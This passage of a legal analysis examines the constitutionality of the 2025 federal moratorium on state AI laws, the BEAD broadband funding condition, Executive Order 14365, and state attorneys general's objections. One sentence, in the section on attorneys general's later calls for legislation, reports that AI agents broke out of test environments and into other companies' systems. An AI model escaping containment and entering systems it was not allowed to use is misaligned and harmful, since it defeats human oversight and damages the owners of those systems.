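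The condition would still have been unclear. The exception for general laws depended on the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden", and a state that misjudged its meaning might have lost its whole broadband award. In West Virginia v. Department of the Treasury (2023), a federal appeals court ruled for 13 states that had challenged a condition on pandemic aid. Congress had barred states from using the aid to offset tax cuts "directly or indirectly", and the court held that they could not tell what they had agreed to. The moratorium was open to the same objection. The public disagreement between Cruz and Cantwell over $42 billion would also have helped the states show that they could not tell what they stood to lose.

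### What does AI regulation have to do with broadband?

In Dole the Court found a direct link between the drinking age and highway safety, because young people were driving to neighboring states where they could drink legally. Justice O'Connor dissented, arguing that Congress could attach conditions on how a state spends a grant but could not use the grant to regulate drinking in general. The Senate version would have failed her test, but the Court has not adopted that test. Killion describes the required degree of connection as unsettled, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a grant condition solely because it was too loosely related to the grant's purpose.

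The Senate's drafters tried to connect the moratorium to BEAD money by making AI infrastructure a permitted use of it. That connection is reasonable for the new $500 million, since Congress could want the states it pays to deploy AI not to obstruct its use. It is harder to defend for the original funds, because a law on automated hiring in Salt Lake City has no obvious effect on whether a rural house gets broadband. Defenders could answer that the amendment also let states spend their original awards on AI, which might have been enough under a test as lenient as Dole's.

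### Could AI companies have sued the states?

Bullock and Arnold thought companies could probably have enforced the moratorium in court because of the wording of subsection (q). It stated that no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws and did not leave enforcement to the Commerce Department. The BEAD statute also did not make the loss of funds the only remedy. They compared the moratorium to the Airline Deregulation Act, which airlines used in Morales v. Trans World Airlines (1992) to stop Texas from enforcing rules on fare advertising.

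The Supreme Court has been less willing to allow private suits under spending laws. In Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center (2015), it refused to let health care providers sue over a Medicaid payment condition, partly because Congress had provided for withholding funds. In Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic, decided five days before the Senate's vote on the moratorium, it again described the loss of federal money as the typical remedy. Subsection (q) resembles the airline law more than either Medicaid provision, so Bullock and Arnold may still have been right. A company might also have cited the moratorium in its defense if a state sued it.

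Private enforcement would have weakened the claim that the moratorium was only a bargain. A legislature might accept the money, and two years later its successor might want to return it and enforce a new AI law. The state could still choose to do so if the only penalty were financial, but if a company could obtain an injunction, the state would have to leave its law unenforced until the five years ended, however much it repaid. A court might then treat subsection (q) as a direct prohibition and ask, as in Murphy, whether it regulated private actors or commanded the state. Supporters would reply that the state had consented. That reply is substantial because a state's acceptance makes a grant condition binding, but New York v. United States held that state officials cannot consent to powers the Constitution denies to Congress.

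### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump revived the funding condition without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he directed the Commerce Department to issue a policy notice within 90 days making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment funds", the money left over after states had paid for their broadband projects. Those states would keep their construction grants. The leftover money came to about $21 billion, partly because NTIA had rewritten the program in June 2025 to favor the cheapest technology.

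Sean Conway, a former general counsel of NTIA, discussed the order the next day in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). He thought the BEAD statute gave the agency's head wide discretion, so a claim that NTIA had exceeded its authority could be hard to win. He saw possible constitutional problems with coercion and relatedness, and was most interested in how NTIA would connect AI laws to the purposes of BEAD. The order had already suggested one connection, that fragmented state rules threaten AI applications that rely on fast networks.

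McGrail considered coercion the weaker objection. He estimated that West Virginia's leftover funds, about $570 million, equaled 2.8 percent of its annual budget, and that the most exposed states would lose 2 to 3 percent. He disagreed with Conway about NTIA's authority. Congress fixed each state's allocation by formula and let NTIA judge whether a state's proposed use of the money serves the public interest. In McGrail's view, this allows NTIA to reject a wasteful project, but not to withhold a state's allocation because of its AI laws. Otherwise, he argued, NTIA could also withhold broadband money over state cryptocurrency rules. He added that courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides such an important question or conditions grants on state policy, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

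McGrail's reading seems the better one and has some precedent. In 2017 the Justice Department attached immigration conditions to grants for local police. Most of the appeals courts that considered the conditions held that Congress had not authorized them, though one disagreed. However, BEAD's rules on judicial review favor the administration. The statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the usual law on challenging agency actions and directs the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to uphold them unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits do not protect a decision the agency had no power to make, or do not cover constitutional claims.

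NTIA has not yet given a court much to review. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that the agency missed the March 2026 deadline for the notice and that its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that it had made "no final decision". On September 3 NTIA opened some of the leftover money to a new round of construction but postponed guidance on other uses, in which it will also have to identify the states excluded because of their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that states were still waiting at the end of September, when six senators from both parties pressed for the guidance.

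No court is known to have ruled on the AI condition, and a judge would probably consider a challenge premature until NTIA issues the condition. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) reports that a federal judge held that Trump could not unilaterally end the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act. The ruling supports the principle that Congress controls federal spending, but adding a condition to a grant is a smaller step than ending a program.

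California has already faced a similar choice over its internet rules. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the state could have $1.42 billion in BEAD money on terms that would stop it from enforcing those rules for 14 years. In November, California took the money but disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Conway had predicted something like this, noting that states have usually tolerated grant terms they dislike. If NTIA tries to take the money back, California could give the courts their first chance to decide how far the federal government can use BEAD to suspend state law.

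## Did state attorneys general argue that the moratorium was unconstitutional?

No state attorney general is known to have argued during the debate in May and June 2025 that Congress lacked the power to enact the moratorium. Attorneys general were among its most prominent opponents, but they attacked it as bad policy. Rubenstein nevertheless later credited them with the constitutional objection. If Congress had enacted either version, they would probably have led the legal challenge, because they represent their states in court.

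### The letter of May 16

Forty attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on May 16, 2025, six days before the House passed the moratorium. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, and two Democrats, Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont, led the letter, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025).

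The attorneys general warned that the ban would disrupt hundreds of existing and pending laws from legislatures of both parties. Their examples included laws against AI-generated explicit material and deceptive deepfakes, limits on software that sets rents, restrictions on spam calls and texts, and requirements that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI. They complained that Congress had nothing to replace these protections. They cited neither the Tenth Amendment nor any court decision.

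Several signers also issued their own statements. Skrmetti said that state and federal efforts together had been "barely enough to protect consumers from Big Tech". Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general, said in a release from his office that a ten-year limit was dangerous given how fast AI was changing. South Carolina's Alan Wilson, a Republican, came closest to a constitutional complaint in criticizing "federal overreach", according to Legal Newsline's *Attorneys general oppose federal move limiting state control over AI* (2025). "Overreach" can mean that Congress has exceeded its powers, but politicians also use it for any federal law they think intrusive. The reason Wilson gave was that South Carolina had been working hard to protect its citizens.

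Obernolte answered the attorneys general on May 20, calling their claims unfounded and saying that states could still enforce traditional consumer protection laws, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). Both sides were arguing about how many state laws the ban would reach, not whether Congress could pass it.

### The June 18 press conference

In his Arizona Law Review article, Rubenstein wrote that legal scholars and state attorneys general had warned that a direct federal command not to legislate was likely unconstitutional. For this he cited his own Just Security essay and a press release about a June 18 event where Skrmetti and Brown joined Senators Cantwell and Blackburn. He cited the May letter only to show that 40 attorneys general opposed the moratorium.

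The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* does not support the part of his sentence about attorneys general. The nearest thing in it to a constitutional claim is Skrmetti's remark that "our nation is built on checks and balances", which followed his warning that Americans would spend ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". Skrmetti was describing states as a check on technology companies, and he did not mention any limit on Congress.

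The full transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), does not contain that claim either. Skrmetti spoke mostly about enforcement. He cited cases in which, he said, meat producers and landlords had used AI to fix prices. He said that existing law clearly covered that conduct and that states could argue the moratorium's exceptions protected such cases. But he expected companies to reply that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case involving a product with an AI component.

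Brown listed Washington laws that he thought the moratorium would invalidate, including those on deepfakes of political candidates, fabricated sexual images and forged digital likenesses. He conceded that "the federal government has the ability to preempt state regulation of AI", which he thought everyone recognized, but said that it "really shouldn't" do so without other federal protections.

Brown may have conceded less than it seems, because Rubenstein also accepts that Congress can preempt state AI laws and objects only to the method. Brown didn't address that distinction, but he was speaking about this particular ban. He treated the absence of federal rules as a reason for Congress not to use its power, while Rubenstein thought it meant Congress had no power to act in this way. A company defending the moratorium would have quoted Brown, though a remark at a press conference would not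 have stopped Washington from challenging the law later.

### Lacking a power and misusing it

If Congress lacks the power to pass a law, a court can strike it down, even if the policy is sensible and a large majority voted for it. An argument that Congress should not use a power is an appeal to legislators, and gives a judge no reason to strike down the law if they pass it anyway. Riggs, in his post for the Yale Journal on Regulation, disliked the policy but defended Congress's power to adopt it. Someone could also think that a national pause on AI laws was wise but that Congress had chosen an unconstitutional way to impose it.

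The two claims were easy to confuse in 2025 because critics making either one pointed to the lack of federal AI rules. On June 23, California's privacy regulator and the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont wrote to Senate leaders about the Senate version. They called it "highly unusual" for Congress to preempt state action without any corresponding federal law (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Rubenstein had called the House ban both "unusual" and "likely unconstitutional", but the state officials did not argue in their letter that the Senate version was unconstitutional. They were concerned that residents would lose rights they already had, such as the right to opt out of some automated decisions, while Congress deliberated.

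They also noted that federal laws on medical and financial privacy let states adopt stronger protections. Congress has often legislated this way, but those laws do not require it to do so for AI.

The June 23 letter also addressed the funding condition. The signers objected to any proposal that would "unduly constrain" state authority over AI, whether through direct preemption or conditions on federal funds. The two are legally very different, but the signers did not argue that the condition was coercive or that Congress was changing the terms of grants the states had already accepted. They wrote that the moratorium was "not germane to the budget", but this most likely referred to the Byrd Rule, because they did not discuss how AI laws relate to broadband.

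Many state officials also described the states as "laboratories of democracy", as Brown did on June 18. The phrase goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932) that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Brandeis was dissenting from the Supreme Court's decision to strike down an Oklahoma law on the sale of ice. He was urging judges to tolerate state experiments, and the case involved no act of Congress. His argument is a good reason for Congress to leave room for state AI laws, but it does not show that the Constitution requires Congress to do so.

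Attorneys general have continued to ask Congress for AI legislation. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, 26 of them called for immediate federal regulation that would preserve states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They assumed that Congress can regulate AI companies, but did not concede that it can block state regulation without regulating the companies itself.

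### State legislators and a possible test case

State legislators were more willing to invoke the Constitution. The National Conference of State Legislatures did so in a June 5 letter. On June 26, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, held an online event where eight Republican state lawmakers spoke against the moratorium. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* quotes Utah state senator Heidi Balderree as saying that "it's a constitutional issue" when the federal government interferes with states as "learning laboratories". In a statement the same day, Connecticut state senator James Maroney, a Democrat, called the moratorium "a significant overreach into states rights".

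Balderree's remark is too broad as a legal argument. Federal law interferes with state policy whenever it validly preempts a state law, so interference alone cannot make a statute unconstitutional. But her remark shows that some Republicans saw the moratorium as a threat to the states' place in the constitutional system, not only as bad AI policy.

Brandon Guffey, a Republican state representative in South Carolina, said that if the moratorium passed, he would first pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court". For that challenge to arise under the House version, South Carolina would have had to enforce the new law against a company, not just pass it. The company would then have cited the moratorium in its defense, and the state could have replied that the moratorium was unconstitutional. South Carolina would probably have relied on its attorney general to make that argument, so Wilson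 would have had to turn his complaint about overreach into a legal claim.

State lawmakers also made policy arguments. In 2026, the Great American AI Act revived preemption with a three-year limit. In a June 16 letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers wrote that the act would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" during rapid technological change.

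### Constitutional claims against the executive branch

Attorneys general did make constitutional arguments about AI laws late in 2025, but directed them at the executive branch. In November the press obtained a draft of what became Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser called attempts to coerce states by illegally withholding funds "unlawful and unconstitutional" and promised to go to court if the administration adopted the draft.

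In the same letter, Weiser took a much milder view of Congress's powers. He opposed a broad moratorium without federal rules, but he wrote that the best framework would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. He also acknowledged that Colorado's own AI law imposed unnecessary costs and needed revision. Weiser had helped lead the May letter, so his position shows that an attorney general could strongly oppose the moratorium without objecting to preemption in principle.

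The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had also suggested, in September, that it might use its authority over communications to preempt state AI laws. In December Weiser led a group of 23 attorneys general in opposing the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* and National Law Review's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025). The business news site PYMNTS reported that they argued the agency cannot preempt state laws on subjects it has no authority to regulate. They also relied on the major questions doctrine, the requirement of clear congressional authorization that McGrail invoked against the executive order. They added that sweeping preemption would raise "serious Tenth Amendment concerns" by intruding on traditional state responsibilities.

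This is the closest that any group of attorneys general is known to have come to making the constitutional case against the moratorium, but most of the argument would not work against a statute. Congress does not need another body's authorization to legislate, and it can preempt state laws even in areas that states have traditionally regulated if it makes its intention clear. The commandeering objection depends on whom a federal law regulates, not on its subject. The attorneys general also asked the FCC to let Congress determine "whether and how federal preemption should occur", in the words of Mondaq's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws*. They are unlikely to have made that request if they thought Congress had no power at all to preempt state AI laws, though it left them free to challenge a particular method.

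### The defense bill

By then Congress had already considered a second moratorium. On November 17, 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, and President Trump endorsed the effort the next day (Alvarez 2025, Center for American Progress). The defense bill was not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd Rule did not apply and the drafters did not need to attach the moratorium to a grant. They could have returned to an outright ban like the House version of the first moratorium, which would have revived the commandeering question.

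On November 21, California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to congressional leaders that preemption would "undermine the federalist system" (California Attorney General, 2025). He wanted any federal AI law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules. Congress can set either a floor or a ceiling when it regulates private companies, so Bonta's request was about how Congress should use its power.

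Four days later, 36 attorneys general sent a joint letter. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, counted 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents. Weiser did not sign, but wrote separately to support the group's opposition to a broad moratorium.

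One signer, Idaho's Republican attorney general Raúl Labrador, did mention the Constitution, but he did not call the proposed ban unconstitutional. The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt* reported that he said he would never support the federal government telling a state what it could do to protect its citizens "within the framework of the Constitution". His wording implies that Idaho was acting within its constitutional rights.

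In November, the attorneys general still objected mainly that broad preemption would prevent states from responding quickly to new dangers. *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes their letter as a short follow-up that repeated their position from May. This time they put more emphasis on recent harms, including "delusional generative AI outputs" and AI tools that engaged children in inappropriate ways, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They also offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" to address AI. In December, Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium.
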